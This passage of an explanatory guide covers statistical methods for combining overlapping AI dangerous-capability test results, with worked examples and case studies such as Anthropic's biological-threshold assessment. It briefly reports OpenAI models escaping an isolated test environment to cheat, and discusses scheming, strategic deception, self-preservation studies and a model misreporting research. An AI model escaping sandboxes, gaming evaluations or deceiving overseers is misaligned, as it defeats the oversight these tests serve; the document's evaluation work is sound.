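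The model's errors in reading the same memo had a correlation of about 0.72. If those errors had been independent, the 32 estimates would have carried as much information as about 2.8 independent estimates, because they all relied on the same memo. With the correlated errors, they carried only as much as about 1.2. A test suite has the same two sources of overlap if one AI grader marks several tests drawn from one item pool. Correcting only for the shared pool would not account for correlated errors in the grading.

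### Why the formula is a shortcut for clear and crossing results

Clemen and Winkler's formula is exact when errors are normally distributed and equally correlated, and they judged that the normal model should often be a reasonable approximation. But clear and crossing results are not normally distributed, so using the formula as an exponent on the likelihood ratio for these results is a shortcut.

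The shortcut is sometimes close to the exact result. For three agreeing reports, it gives weights of 1.88 at δ = 0.3 and 1.36 at δ = 0.6, while Shao and colleagues calculate exact weights of 1.70 and 1.27. The shortcut therefore overstates the evidence by 10 percent and 7 percent, respectively.

The formula does much worse when one rare problem can make every test miss the danger. In the earlier example with a 10 percent chance of a blind setup, the correlation between two tests among dangerous models was only 0.16. The formula counts eight such tests as 3.7 independent tests and gives a ratio of about 1 in 35, but the exact ratio is 1 in 10. An average correlation can't distinguish frequent small overlaps from a rare failure that affects every test, and the rare failure matters most when all the results are clear.

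### Build a joint model

A joint model calculates the probability of the whole pattern of results for a dangerous model and for a harmless one, then divides the first by the second. It is the best choice when evaluators understand what links the tests and have at least rough estimates of how strong the links are.

A hierarchical model builds on Eckhardt and Lee's idea that some dangerous models are harder to detect than others. If each test misses a given dangerous model with probability θ, the chance of eight clear results is θ⁸. The analyst then averages θ⁸ over an assumed distribution of θ.

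Suppose the average miss rate is 30 percent and the correlation between tests is 0.5. If θ follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities, 7.7 percent of dangerous models come out clear on all eight tests. If the tests are independent on harmless models, 66 percent of harmless models do. The ratio is 7.7/66, or about 1 to 9.

The same average miss rate and correlation could also arise in a different way. Suppose a fifth of dangerous models look the same as harmless ones on every test, while each test misses only 14 percent of the rest. About 13 percent of dangerous models then get eight clear results, and the ratio is 1 in 5. The evaluator can't distinguish the two cases using results from pairs of tests, and so needs to know how often several tests miss the same positive control.

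| Assumption about the eight tests | Method | Ratio for eight clear results | Chance of danger from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | Full multiplication | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Two separate families, correlation 0.5 within each | Joint model | 1 in 44 | 2% |
| Two separate families, copies within each | Count each source once | 1 in 10 | 9% |
| One group, correlation 0.5, miss rates follow a beta distribution | Joint model | 1 in 9 | 10% |
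| One group, correlation 0.5 | Effective number | 1 in 8 | 11% |
| One group, correlation 0.5, a fifth of dangerous models look harmless | Joint model | 1 in 5 | 17% |

When the correlation within each family is 0.5, counting once makes the two-family suite look about four times less reassuring than it is. Still, the five ratios that allow for overlap all lie between 1 in 5 and 1 in 44, far from the ratio that assumes independence. So for many decisions, allowing for overlap at all matters more than choosing the perfect correction.

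When test results share several causes, a Bayesian network may be easier to build. It is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain fact and arrows show which facts directly influence others. One node might represent whether the model has the capability, another whether the elicitation setup works, and a third whether the grader is reliable. Arrows connect each of these to the test results it affects. The analyst supplies a probability table for every node, and software updates the probabilities when results arrive.

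### When a second argument adds little

Safety engineers face a similar problem when they support one claim with separate arguments, which they call legs. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) used a Bayesian network to examine how much a second leg helps. The claim they considered was that a safety system fails fewer than 1 in 1,000 times when it is needed.

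The first leg was a long series of tests without a failure. It relied on an oracle, the procedure for deciding whether the system responded correctly in each test. The second leg was a formal verification that the program met its specification. Either leg could be misleading, because the oracle could miss failures and the specification could be wrong. A single misunderstanding of what the system should do could cause both problems.

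In one example, each leg alone left a 12 percent doubt about the claim, and the two together left 4.5 percent. Multiplying the two doubts as if the legs were independent would have given 1.4 percent.

Whether the assumptions tend to fail together can matter more than how strong either leg is. In another example, the specification had a 20 percent chance of being wrong, and 4,602 tests found no failures. The doubt remaining after both legs was 0.02 percent if the oracle was sound whenever the specification was wrong, but 9.8 percent if the oracle was also wrong in all those cases.

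A second leg can add almost nothing even if it is persuasive by itself. In a third example, confidence in the claim was 59.1 percent before any evidence. Testing alone raised it to 70.8 percent and verification alone to 67.018 percent. Adding the tests after verification raised it only to 67.025 percent. The assessor had given a 43 percent chance that the specification and oracle were both wrong, and after verification that possibility accounted for most of the remaining doubt. The tests gave no evidence against it because a faulty oracle would have reported no failures whether or not any occurred.

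### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright also found a case in which a second successful leg reduced confidence. Confidence was 80.0 percent before any evidence. Successful verification alone raised it to 96.6 percent, and successful testing alone to 99.96 percent. With both, it was 96.7 percent, lower than with testing alone.

The reason is that a wrong specification could also explain the success. In this example, perfect programs are rare, and an imperfect one almost never passes verification against a correct specification. The model also includes the cautious assumption that every program passes against a wrong specification. A pass is therefore strong evidence that the specification is wrong. The successful verification raised the chance of a wrong specification from 0.04 percent, after the tests alone, to 3.7 percent. If the specification is wrong, the oracle probably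 is too, so the clean test record also lost much of its value as evidence.

Something similar could happen in a capability suite. If a model fails even easy tasks that weak models complete, broken test software may be a better explanation than lack of ability. Every other result from the same software that found no dangerous capability would then be less reassuring. Evaluators can detect this problem by including easy tasks.

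Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that some of the beliefs in their example look unrealistic, and they take no position on whether real experts would hold beliefs that lead to such a reversal. They found no opposite case, in which adding successful tests to a supportive verification lowered confidence. But even their simplified network, with 12 adjustable quantities for this pattern of evidence, surprised them, and they regard that as "a strong warning against a naive trust" in the numbers such networks produce.

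An analyst can enter the results one at a time and look for an explanation whenever the probability moves in an unexpected direction. It also helps to vary the least certain inputs, especially the chance that two assumptions fail together.

### Combining p-values

Some tests, especially trials with human participants, report p-values instead of clear or crossing results. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if a null hypothesis is true. In a trial of biological assistance, the null hypothesis might be that people do no better with the model than with the internet alone. A small p-value is then evidence that the model helps.

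Ronald Fisher's method combines *k* independent p-values by calculating

X = −2(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₖ)

If every null hypothesis is true and the *k* tests are independent, Fisher's statistic X follows a chi-squared distribution with 2*k* degrees of freedom. Ten p-values of 0.10 give an X of 46.1 and a combined p-value of about 0.0008, which is strong evidence of danger if they came from independent trials. If all ten are copies of one result, the combined p-value should still be 0.10, so Fisher's method greatly overstates the evidence.

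Brown's correction keeps X but compares it with a different distribution. With independent results, X has a mean of 2*k* and a variance of 4*k*. Positive dependence increases the variance but doesn't change the mean, so the correction rescales the chi-squared distribution to match both. For ten copies, the variance is 400 instead of 40, and the corrected p-value is 0.10, as it should be. If the terms in the sum instead have pairwise correlations of 0.5, the variance is 220 and the corrected p-value is about 0.06.

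Brown's method requires the covariances between the terms, so it suits cases where the dependence is known or well estimated. Without them, Fisher's method can still rule out significance when the results are positively dependent. If the results aren't significant when treated as independent, accounting for the dependence won't make them significant. A non-significant result doesn't show that the model is harmless, because the trials may have been too small to detect the help it gave.

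### Average e-values when the dependence is unknown

E-values are a newer measure of evidence that evaluators can combine without knowing how the results are related. An e-value is a non-negative score whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so a large score is evidence against that hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance of a score of 20 or more is at most 1 in 20.

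To look for evidence that the model is not dangerous, the evaluator takes "the model is dangerous" as the null hypothesis. In the eight-test suite, a clear result then has an e-value of 0.95/0.30, or 3.17, and a crossing result has one of 0.05/0.70, or 0.07. For a dangerous model, the expected e-value is 0.30 × 3.17 + 0.70 × 0.07, which is 1.

The average of several e-values is also an e-value, even when they are related, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. To multiply e-values, each new one must still have an expected value of at most 1 given the earlier results, and overlapping tests generally don't meet that condition.

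Averaging e-values greatly reduces statistical power. Eight clear results have an average e-value of 3.17, the same as a single clear result, while their product is about 10,000. This caution is justified if the tests could depend on each other in any way, since all eight might miss the same 30 percent of dangerous models. P-values also lose strength when converted to e-values. A standard conversion, 1 ÷ (2√*p*), turns a p-value of 0.10 into an e-value of 1.6, and ten copies still average 1.6.

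Averaging also dilutes a single alarming result. Seven clear results and one crossing have an average e-value of 2.8, not much lower than the average for eight clear results. An evaluator who thinks one crossing should decide the overall judgment needs a separate rule.

The guarantee holds even when the dependence between tests is unknown, but it can fail if the assumed miss rate is too low. If each test actually misses 50 percent of dangerous models, the expected score for a dangerous model is 1.6 instead of 1, and the stated error rate no longer holds. Evaluators should therefore base the e-value on a cautious upper estimate of the miss rate from positive controls.

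### Check summaries written by language models

A language model that summarises test results must also weight related results appropriately. A natural precaution is to tell it to count each source only once. Shao and colleagues tested this on four commercial models, using 2,976 of their artificial cases. The prompt included which reports shared a source and exactly how the reports arose. Each model gave its probability with and without an instruction to use only the first report from each source.

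Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost perfect answers without the instruction. When given it, they followed it exactly, and their answers got worse whenever that meant discarding evidence. Their error rose from almost zero to 0.044 when the reports were independent. The instruction was harmless only when the reports were copies.

For Claude Haiku 5.5, the effect of the instruction varied with how dependent the reports were. Without the instruction, the model gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of dependence. The instruction raised its error from 0.014 to 0.043 when the reports were independent and cut it from 0.031 to 0.001 when they were copies.

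GPT-6 Luna tended to stay close to the starting probability whatever the reports contained. When the reports were independent, the instruction lowered the model's error from 0.079 to 0.065, even though its answer matched the rule's in only 165 of 744 cases. In nearly all of those 165 cases, the rule's answer equaled the starting probability. At the other levels of dependence, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

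How closely a model follows the instruction is therefore a poor guide to whether the instruction helps. When the results were independent, the two models that followed it perfectly worsened the most, and the model that followed it least was the only one to improve. A milder note telling models to avoid both overcounting and undercounting did almost no harm but usually helped little.

The strong results for Opus and Sol also depended on information that test reports rarely provide. In an exploratory follow-up, the researchers described the dependence in words instead of giving its numerical value. Opus then came within 0.001 of the full-information answer in 319 of 998 cases, and Sol in 435. Both had done so in all 998 cases when given the numerical value.

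Before relying on an AI-written summary of a test suite, an evaluator can give the same model artificial results that overlap in a similar way and have a known correct answer. Running this check with and without the proposed instruction shows whether the instruction helps that model. The evaluator needs to repeat the check whenever the model or the prompt changes. It is safer to do the final calculation in a short program that people can inspect, and to use the language model only to explain the result.

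## Decide whether one result should settle the matter

Evaluators can apply a simple decision rule to the results instead of calculating a combined likelihood ratio. For example, they might treat a model as dangerous if any test gives a crossing result. Such rules are easy to set in advance and to audit, but each one assumes something about what the tests measure and how they are related.

### Simple rules on the eight-test suite

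Engineers who merge readings from several sensors face the same choice. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes an OR rule, under which one sensor is enough to raise the alarm, an AND rule, which requires all of them, and a *k*-out-of-*n* rule, of which majority vote is one case. Its formulas for the rules' error rates assume the sensors are independent.

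The table applies these rules to the eight hypothetical tests. The last column adds a 10 percent chance that a shared setup blinds every test. Each test still catches 70 percent of dangerous models overall, so it has to catch 77 percent when the setup works. (In the earlier blind-spot example, 70 percent was the rate for a working setup.)

| Treat the model as dangerous if | Harmless models flagged | Dangerous models detected, independent tests | Dangerous models detected, 10% shared blind spot |
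|---|---|---|---|
| Any test crosses | 34% | 99.99% | 93% |
| At least two cross | 6% | 99.9% | 91% |
| At least three cross | 0.6% | 99% | 90% |
| A majority (five or more) cross | 0.002% | 81% | 82% |
| All eight cross | almost none | 6% | 11% |

The "any" rule detects the largest share of dangerous models but also flags a third of the harmless ones. With the blind spot, it catches nearly all of the 90 percent of dangerous models for which the setup works, plus about another 3 percent that cross the threshold on some test by chance. The "all" rule does better with the blind spot than without it because the tests' results agree more often, but it still misses about nine in ten dangerous models.

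Evaluators could reduce false alarms by requiring two or three crossings. Pollanen (2026) studies this kind of rule in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, for a developer that must pick acceptable models from a pool with 100 unacceptable models for every acceptable one. Each test has the same error rates as in the eight-test suite, and the developer wants 99 percent of released models to be acceptable. With 20 independent tests, it can meet that target by releasing any model that is clear on at least 15, and it still releases almost every acceptable model.

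Correlation between tests removes most of that freedom. Pollanen measures it between the underlying scores of models with the same true status. A developer that requires a clear result on every test needs 8 tests to reach the target if they are independent, 74 if the correlation is 0.3, and 5,182 if it is 0.5. The share of acceptable models it keeps falls from 66 percent to 30 percent and then to under 10 percent. Extra tests make a release more trustworthy, but each one also adds a chance that an acceptable model crosses the threshold by mistake.

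Misjudging the correlation can do more harm than choosing a slightly wrong rule. In another of Pollanen's examples, a developer has 500 versions of a model, 10 of them acceptable, and releases those that are clear on all 12 tests. On average, it releases 0.4 unacceptable versions if the correlation is 0.2, but 4.3 if it is 0.4. Pollanen also shows that a single effective number of tests generally cannot reproduce both error rates, so an evaluator who uses an effective number to discount clear results shouldn't use the same number to predict false alarms.

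These figures depend on Pollanen's model of correlation, in which a large enough suite can reach any target short of perfection. But if the setup had a 10 percent chance of being blind, at most 9 percent of the models released from the 100-to-1 pool would be acceptable, however many tests the developer ran.

### Alternative routes to harm

The right rule also depends on how the tested abilities lead to harm. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, a framework from the AI security company Irregular, notes that several combinations of capabilities can usually make an attack possible. A model poses the risk if it meets every requirement in at least one combination. This means applying an "all" rule within each combination and an "any" rule across them.

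Suppose one route into a company's network requires writing a convincing scam email and then moving from computer to computer. Another requires finding a software flaw and writing code to exploit it. A model that crosses on scam emails and on moving through the network can complete the first route. A model that crosses on scam emails and on finding flaws can't complete either. Both models have two crossing results out of four, so a rule based only on the number of crossings can't distinguish them.

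If each test covers a complete alternative route, one reliable result that crosses the threshold can settle the matter. Negative results on the other routes don't make a usable route less dangerous. Suppose a model can use just one of eight such routes. At the error rates in the example, the "any" rule flags it 79 percent of the time, while the majority rule flags it about once in 7,000 times.

A result that crosses the threshold has to be reliable because the "any" rule flags 34 percent of harmless models. Evaluators could require each crossing to recur on fresh questions. If the errors in the two rounds are independent, this cuts false alarms to 2 percent, but it also cuts detection of the one-route model from 79 to 50 percent. If a single repeat does not cross the threshold, it is safer to investigate the original result than to dismiss it.

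Whether one result should settle the matter depends partly on how the model got its score. CSIS describes a cybersecurity evaluation, disclosed in July 2026, in which OpenAI's models broke out of their isolated test environment and obtained information that helped them cheat. A high score gained this way wouldn't show that a model could do the assigned tasks. But the break-in, which used a previously unknown vulnerability, is evidence of a dangerous ability that the score does not measure.

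### Steps that are all necessary

If a route to harm requires every one of several steps, reliable evidence that a model can't complete one of them can be enough to conclude that it can't complete the route, however well it does on the rest.

But failing to find an ability in one test is much weaker evidence than a reliable inability. If a model could do all eight steps, and each step had an independent test with a 30 percent miss rate, at least one test would still miss the ability 94 percent of the time. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) goes further and argues that evaluations cannot set an upper bound on capability, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has been good enough. Evaluators can strengthen a negative result with positive controls and varied setups, but showing that a model lacks an ability will usually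 take far more work than showing that it has one.

The step must also be necessary. The model's inability to do it does not prevent the harm if the attacker can do it without the model, buy the result, or take a route that avoids the step. Google's argument that one of its models could not cause severe harm by scheming depended on situational awareness (knowledge of itself and its circumstances) and stealth both being necessary. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers work out the routes to harm for themselves and compare them with the developer's. Its own analysis includes severe harm from ordinary unreliability, which would not require a scheming model.

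A developer who wants to argue that a model is not dangerous must identify the routes to harm and find a blocked step in each. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute, organises an argument about cyberattacks in a similar way. It starts with several ways harm could happen, derives proxy tasks from each, and connects the test results to the overall claim. If the developer misses a route, results on the other routes cannot show that it is blocked.

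### Disagreement between tests of the same ability

When several tests measure the same ability, neither one crossing result nor one clear result should decide. If the tests are independent and their error rates are right, the evaluator can calculate what each number of crossings means:

| Crossing results out of eight | Likelihood ratio, independent tests | Likelihood ratio, 10% shared blind spot |
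|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 | 1 in 230 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 7 |
| 3 | 9 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

If a model crosses the threshold on only one of eight tests, the results are evidence that it is harmless, because a dangerous model would rarely stay below the threshold on the other seven, while a harmless one often crosses on one by chance. The results become evidence of danger only at three or more crossings.

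Overlap between the tests can reverse this conclusion. Suppose the seven clear results come from copies of one test and the crossing comes from a separate test. The ratio is 14 × 0.32, or about 4.4, which raises the chance of danger from 50 percent to 82 percent. If all the tests were independent, the same eight results would lower the chance from 50 percent to 0.4 percent.

Majority voting has a similar weakness. Under the classical jury theorem, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows, if each juror is competent and votes independently given the facts. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that this independence requires the true state of the world to be the latest common cause of all the votes. If every juror sees the same misleading evidence, extra jurors can't correct it. Likewise, if tests share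 a misleading item pool, adding more tests from that pool can't correct the error.

When tests disagree, the evaluator should look for an explanation. The table of shared features is a good place to start, since it lists causes such as leaked questions and weak elicitation. The tests may also measure different abilities after all, in which case the evaluator should go back to the routes and steps. Each explanation suggests a check, such as having another grader mark the answers or rerunning a clear test with the elicitation used for the crossing test.

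### One harmful output against a clean record

Within a single test, evaluators often treat one observed failure as more informative than any number of good answers. Kaur shows that this depends on how common failures are. The calculation compares two hypotheses about a model: either it gives harmful output on a proportion *p* of prompts, or it does so half as often. For 520 prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark called AdvBench, the likelihood ratios for the higher rate are

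ratio for no harmful output = [(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*/2)]^520

ratio for one harmful output = 2 × [(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*/2)]^519

The factor of 2 appears because a harmful output is twice as probable at the higher rate. The other factor comes from the prompts that produced nothing harmful, an outcome that is more probable at the lower rate.

| Higher harm rate *p* | Ratio for a clean record | Ratio for one harmful output | Stronger evidence |
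|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 (3.8 bits) | 0.15 (2.8 bits) | Clean record |
| 0.5% | 0.27 (1.9 bits) | 0.54 (0.9 bits) | Clean record |
| 0.1% | 0.77 (0.4 bits) | 1.54 (0.6 bits) | Harmful output |
| 0.01% | 0.97 (0.04 bits) | 1.95 (0.96 bits) | Harmful output |

One harmful output is stronger evidence than a clean record when the harm rate is below about 0.13 percent, and weaker above it. For a halving of the harm rate, this threshold is roughly 0.693 divided by the number of prompts, so it falls to about 0.0007 percent with 100,000 prompts.

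At high rates, one harmful output favours the safer hypothesis. If *p* is 1 percent, the evaluator expects about five harmful outputs at the higher rate and two or three at the lower one, so one is fewer than expected at either rate. When *p* is about 0.27 percent, one harmful output is no evidence either way, and above that it favours the safer hypothesis.

Kaur assumes the prompts are approximately independent trials with the same harm rate. With clusters of 25 and a within-cluster correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts are equivalent to roughly 153 independent ones, and the crossover would move to very roughly 0.45 percent.

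The calculation concerns how often a model does something, while a capability test is usually meant to establish whether it can do it at all. If a model designs a working exploit and evaluators reproduce the result, they have shown that it has the ability. Kaur gives such a finding a likelihood ratio of 1/ε, where ε is the chance that the procedure reports an ability that isn't there. If ε is 1 percent, the ratio is 100, whatever the harm rate. A clean record on ordinary prompts has a ratio close to 1 for this question, because a model with a rare ability might seldom show it. Kaur rejects comparing the 1/ε figure with the ratio for a clean record, because the two figures concern different questions. The comparison would make one failure look about eighteen times as informative as a clean record.

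### Take the highest level that any test detects

When tests form a scale of increasing danger, the "any" rule means reporting the highest level that any test detects. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents an early formal model of this approach. The argument for the rule is that evaluators want to learn of dangerous capabilities as early as possible. Failing other tests doesn't remove an ability that a model has already shown, so the highest level detected is a lower bound on how dangerous the model is.

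The model puts danger on a single scale and gives the suite a detection rate at each level. If that rate is a constant *k*, then

chance of missing that a model is past the threshold = e^(−*kd*)

where *d* is how far the model is beyond the threshold. On average, the estimate falls short of the true level by about 1/*k*. In one of the paper's illustrations, AI danger rises by one unit per time step. The weaker of two suites detects that models have passed the threshold an average of 1.5 steps late, and a suite with four times its detection rate does so 0.5 steps late. If both detection rates drop sharply just beyond the threshold, the weaker suite has a 40 percent chance of never noticing, compared with about 10 percent for the stronger one.

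The highest detected level therefore tends to make a model look safer than it is, and this bias grows where there are fewer tests. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current frontier and tests of more severe dangers. The bias keeps growing if evaluators test only near the frontier, and if they test only for a distant threshold, they may not notice that models are approaching it.

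Bova and colleagues also assume that tests never give false alarms, which are the main weakness of the "any" rule. With false alarms, every added test is another chance to report too high a level, so the combined result can overestimate the level rather than underestimate it. They also give overlap little attention, treating overlapping tests as one composite test and assuming that new tests are independent of old ones at the same level. If new tests share an old test's blind spot, the true detection rate is lower than they assume, and the warning comes later.

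### Which errors a correction prevents

The 34 percent false-alarm rate is an example of the multiple testing problem. It is the chance of at least one false positive when evaluators run eight independent tests on a harmless model, each with a 5 percent false-positive rate. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, so each of the eight must have a false-positive rate of at most 0.625 percent. This keeps the overall rate at or below 5 percent, whether or not the tests are independent.

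Whether that makes the evaluation safer depends on the null hypothesis, the claim that the evidence must overturn. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the null hypothesis that the model's success rate is at or above a stated safety threshold. To rule out a success rate of 1 percent or more at the 5 percent significance level, evaluators need 299 independent attempts with no successes. If they make this claim about eight capabilities, a Bonferroni correction raises the requirement to 505 attempts for each, which makes it harder to declare a model safe. Even without the correction, the paper found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities had too little data for the thresholds implied by their policy claims.

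In uplift trials, which measure how much an AI model increases people's ability to cause harm, the null hypothesis is usually that the model does not help. Correcting for multiple tests therefore makes it harder to declare a model dangerous. A trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting a given benefit at the 5 percent level has only about a 50 percent chance at the 0.625 percent level. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, warn that strict corrections such as Bonferroni can hide real risks, and that overlooking a danger is worse than a false alarm. They recommend reporting both raw and corrected p-values, along with effect sizes and confidence intervals. For results that are not significant, they recommend an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter.

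These positions are compatible. Both reduce the risk of wrongly concluding that a model is safe, but they start from opposite null hypotheses. Evaluators can therefore apply a strict correction when they claim that capabilities are absent and a lenient one when they look for signs of danger.

The need for a correction also depends on the claim. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) argues that researchers should correct when they test a joint null hypothesis, but not when they draw a separate conclusion from each test. "The model helps with at least one of these eight tasks" is a joint claim, so it needs a correction to keep the false alarm rate at 5 percent. "The model helps with task three" does not need one if the evaluators chose task three in advance. If they chose it because it had the most striking result, they are effectively making the joint claim and need the correction.

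Overlap also affects the choice of correction. If all eight trials are copies, the true false-alarm rate without correction is 5 percent, and Bonferroni lowers it to 0.6 percent for no benefit. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a correction based on Simes' method, which sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with one eighth of 5 percent, the next with two eighths, and so on. With eight copies, the largest p-value only has to reach 5 percent, so the false-alarm rate stays at 5 percent. But Simes' method, unlike Bonferroni, is not valid under every form of dependence.

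### Unequal costs move the rule

The number of crossings that should stop a release depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *L* be the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of delaying a harmless one. Kaur shows that releasing the model has the lower expected cost only if

odds that the model is dangerous ≤ 1 ÷ *L*

Suppose the eight tests measure one ability and are independent, and the evaluator starts from even odds that the model is dangerous. The evaluator can then derive the rule directly from the likelihood ratio for each number of crossings. If a wrongful release and a needless delay are equally bad, the evaluator should stop the release at three crossings. If a wrongful release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, two crossings are enough, and if it is 1,000 times as bad, one is enough. High stakes can therefore justify the "any" rule, even though one crossing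 and seven clear results suggest that the model is probably harmless.

With the 10 percent shared blind spot, eight clear results lower the odds only to 1 in 10. If *L* is 100, the evaluator shouldn't release the model based on these tests, whatever their results, and needs a different kind of evidence rather than a stricter rule.

Testing for rarer behaviour takes many more prompts. With even prior odds and *L* at 100, Kaur calculates that to distinguish a harm rate from half that rate, again using a clean record, at least 915 independent prompts are needed if the rate is 1 percent, and about 92,000 if it is 0.01 percent.

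The choice of combination method also matters more when one kind of error is worse than the other. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) compares ways of merging probabilities when someone must decide whether to pay for a review or risk releasing a faulty answer. When a review costs half as much as the loss it would prevent, four of the formulas always lead to the same decision. At other ratios, they can lead to different decisions. Decisions about dangerous capabilities are usually far from the one-half ratio, because a missed danger could do so much more harm than a delay.

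### A voting rule in practice

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) applies an explicit voting rule to published research. Loss of control here means that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system. The review covers 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to it, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. Some studies address more than one property, so there are 25 study-property pairs in total.

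Three of the review's authors scored each pair on whether the study measured the right thing, covered all of it, and would generalise to real conditions. They settled disagreements by majority vote. A single score of "insufficient" makes the study's evidence "speculative", so the review treats each kind of validity as necessary. If no score is "insufficient", the review classes the evidence as weak or strong, and as for or against the property.

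A single strong study decides the judgment on a property, but only if no study with weak or strong evidence points the other way. For situational awareness, one strong and two weak studies found evidence against the property, while two weak studies found evidence for it. Those two opposing studies lowered the judgment from "highly implausible" to "weakly implausible". For autonomous replication, one weak study on each side produced "speculative". Strategic deception was rated "weakly plausible", with four weak studies for it, one against, and two speculative.

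This rule partly protects against double counting, because any number of weak studies still add up to weak evidence. But double counting can still change the direction of the judgment, which depends on which side is dominant. Uuk and colleagues don't mention discounting studies that share methods or models. If another team had repeated the positive replication study with the same setup and flaws, the extra study could have changed the judgment from "speculative" to "weakly plausible".

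Some of the evidence overlaps. Both studies of self-preservation used artificial crisis scenarios that drew the model's attention to a goal. The review acknowledges this shared weakness, but the rule still counts the studies as two votes. Two papers also supply six of the 25 assessments, because each counts towards three properties. Neither is counted twice within a property, but a flaw in either would affect three judgments. The review doesn't combine the eight judgments into an overall probability, which limits the effect of such a flaw. Jin and colleagues faced a similar overlap, because their non-compliance rate could describe both a model's defenses and its potential for harm. They report it once and don't count it as a separate stage.

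The three raters' votes may overlap too. They scored separately and all agreed on 60 percent of the 75 scores, but they used partly shared AI-generated assessments of the studies, so some of that agreement may reflect the same AI comments. The review tested how its conclusions would change with stricter or more generous raters, and the judgment on situational awareness ranged from "highly implausible" to "weakly plausible". The review did not test other voting rules, so it is unclear how much the judgments depend on giving related studies separate votes.

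## Weigh mixed results: what recent assessments did

Anthropic assesses a model by collecting results from many kinds of test and making one overall judgment, rather than counting how many tests point each way. Several times in 2026, that judgment went against the highest scores.

### Strong scores and a negative verdict

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it gives significant help to people with a basic technical background who want to make and use a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the rare specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new one. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the company treats the model as having CB-1 abilities but concludes that it falls short of CB-2. The automated results alone would not suggest that:

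| Automated test | Level that Anthropic set | Mythos 5.1 | Result | Relevant threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 | Crossing | CB-1 |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 0.221, the expert average | 0.58 | Crossing | CB-1 |
| Evading DNA synthesis screening | All criteria met for 10 of 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 | Clear | CB-1 |
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | 75th percentile of 57 people | Above it | Crossing | CB-2 |
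| Predicting which viral shells assemble | Score of a standard protein model | Above it | Crossing | CB-2 |

The first three tests concern known weapons, so they bear mainly on CB-1. A majority rule would still flag the model, since four of the five results cross their thresholds.

The two CB-2 tests are harder to dismiss. In the RNA task, the model studied measurements of unfamiliar sequences, predicted the values for others, and designed new sequences to score as high as possible. It competed with people from the top of the American labour market for this work. One of its eight attempts beat the best of them at prediction, and Anthropic concluded that the model matches top human performers on tasks of this length. Leaked answers are unlikely to explain this result because the sequences are unpublished.

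Anthropic calls each of these tests a "necessary but insufficient" indicator, so a low score is stronger evidence than a high one. Suppose every model with CB-2 abilities crosses the threshold on such a test, and so do 60 percent of strong models without them. Crossing it then gives a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.6, or about 1.7, in favor of CB-2 abilities, while staying below it rules them out.

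The overall judgment therefore relied on human evaluations. In expert red teaming, specialists worked with the model on catastrophic scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means the rare insight of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the three chemistry experts compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. No expert has given any Anthropic model a 4.

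From this work, Anthropic named four weaknesses that it considered disqualifying:

- The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers thought were new, and it tended to return to the same design however people prompted it.
- It accepted the user's framing of a problem and offered over-optimistic plans until someone challenged them.
- It sometimes misreported what published research had found.
- It gave guesses without saying they were guesses, and wrote laboratory plans that ignored the limits it had been given.

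Better prompts and software helped somewhat, but Anthropic says the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained.

One exercise with human participants suggested the opposite. Five teams, each pairing biologists with experts in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists and three had only general microbiologists. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Because CB-2 concerns replacing specialists, this result is some evidence that the model meets it, but very weak evidence. With only five teams, the two specialist teams would take the top two places by chance one time in ten, so even that result would not have clearly shown an advantage for specialists. The specialists also used the model, so the exercise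 did not compare a generalist who had AI with a specialist who had none.

### How much the weaknesses have to outweigh

Anthropic did consider one shared cause. Participants in the human evaluations generally used an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, which the company suspects showed the weaknesses more strongly than the final version. Anthropic kept the verdict because it found similar weaknesses in the final version, but it modestly lowered its confidence.

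Poor elicitation is another possible shared cause. Anthropic writes that getting the most scientific help out of a model is still difficult and error-prone, even for researchers with long experience at it. If the reviewers asked poor questions, several of the weaknesses could appear at once, because a model that accepts the user's framing will answer such questions poorly. The four weaknesses therefore should not count as four independent reasons.

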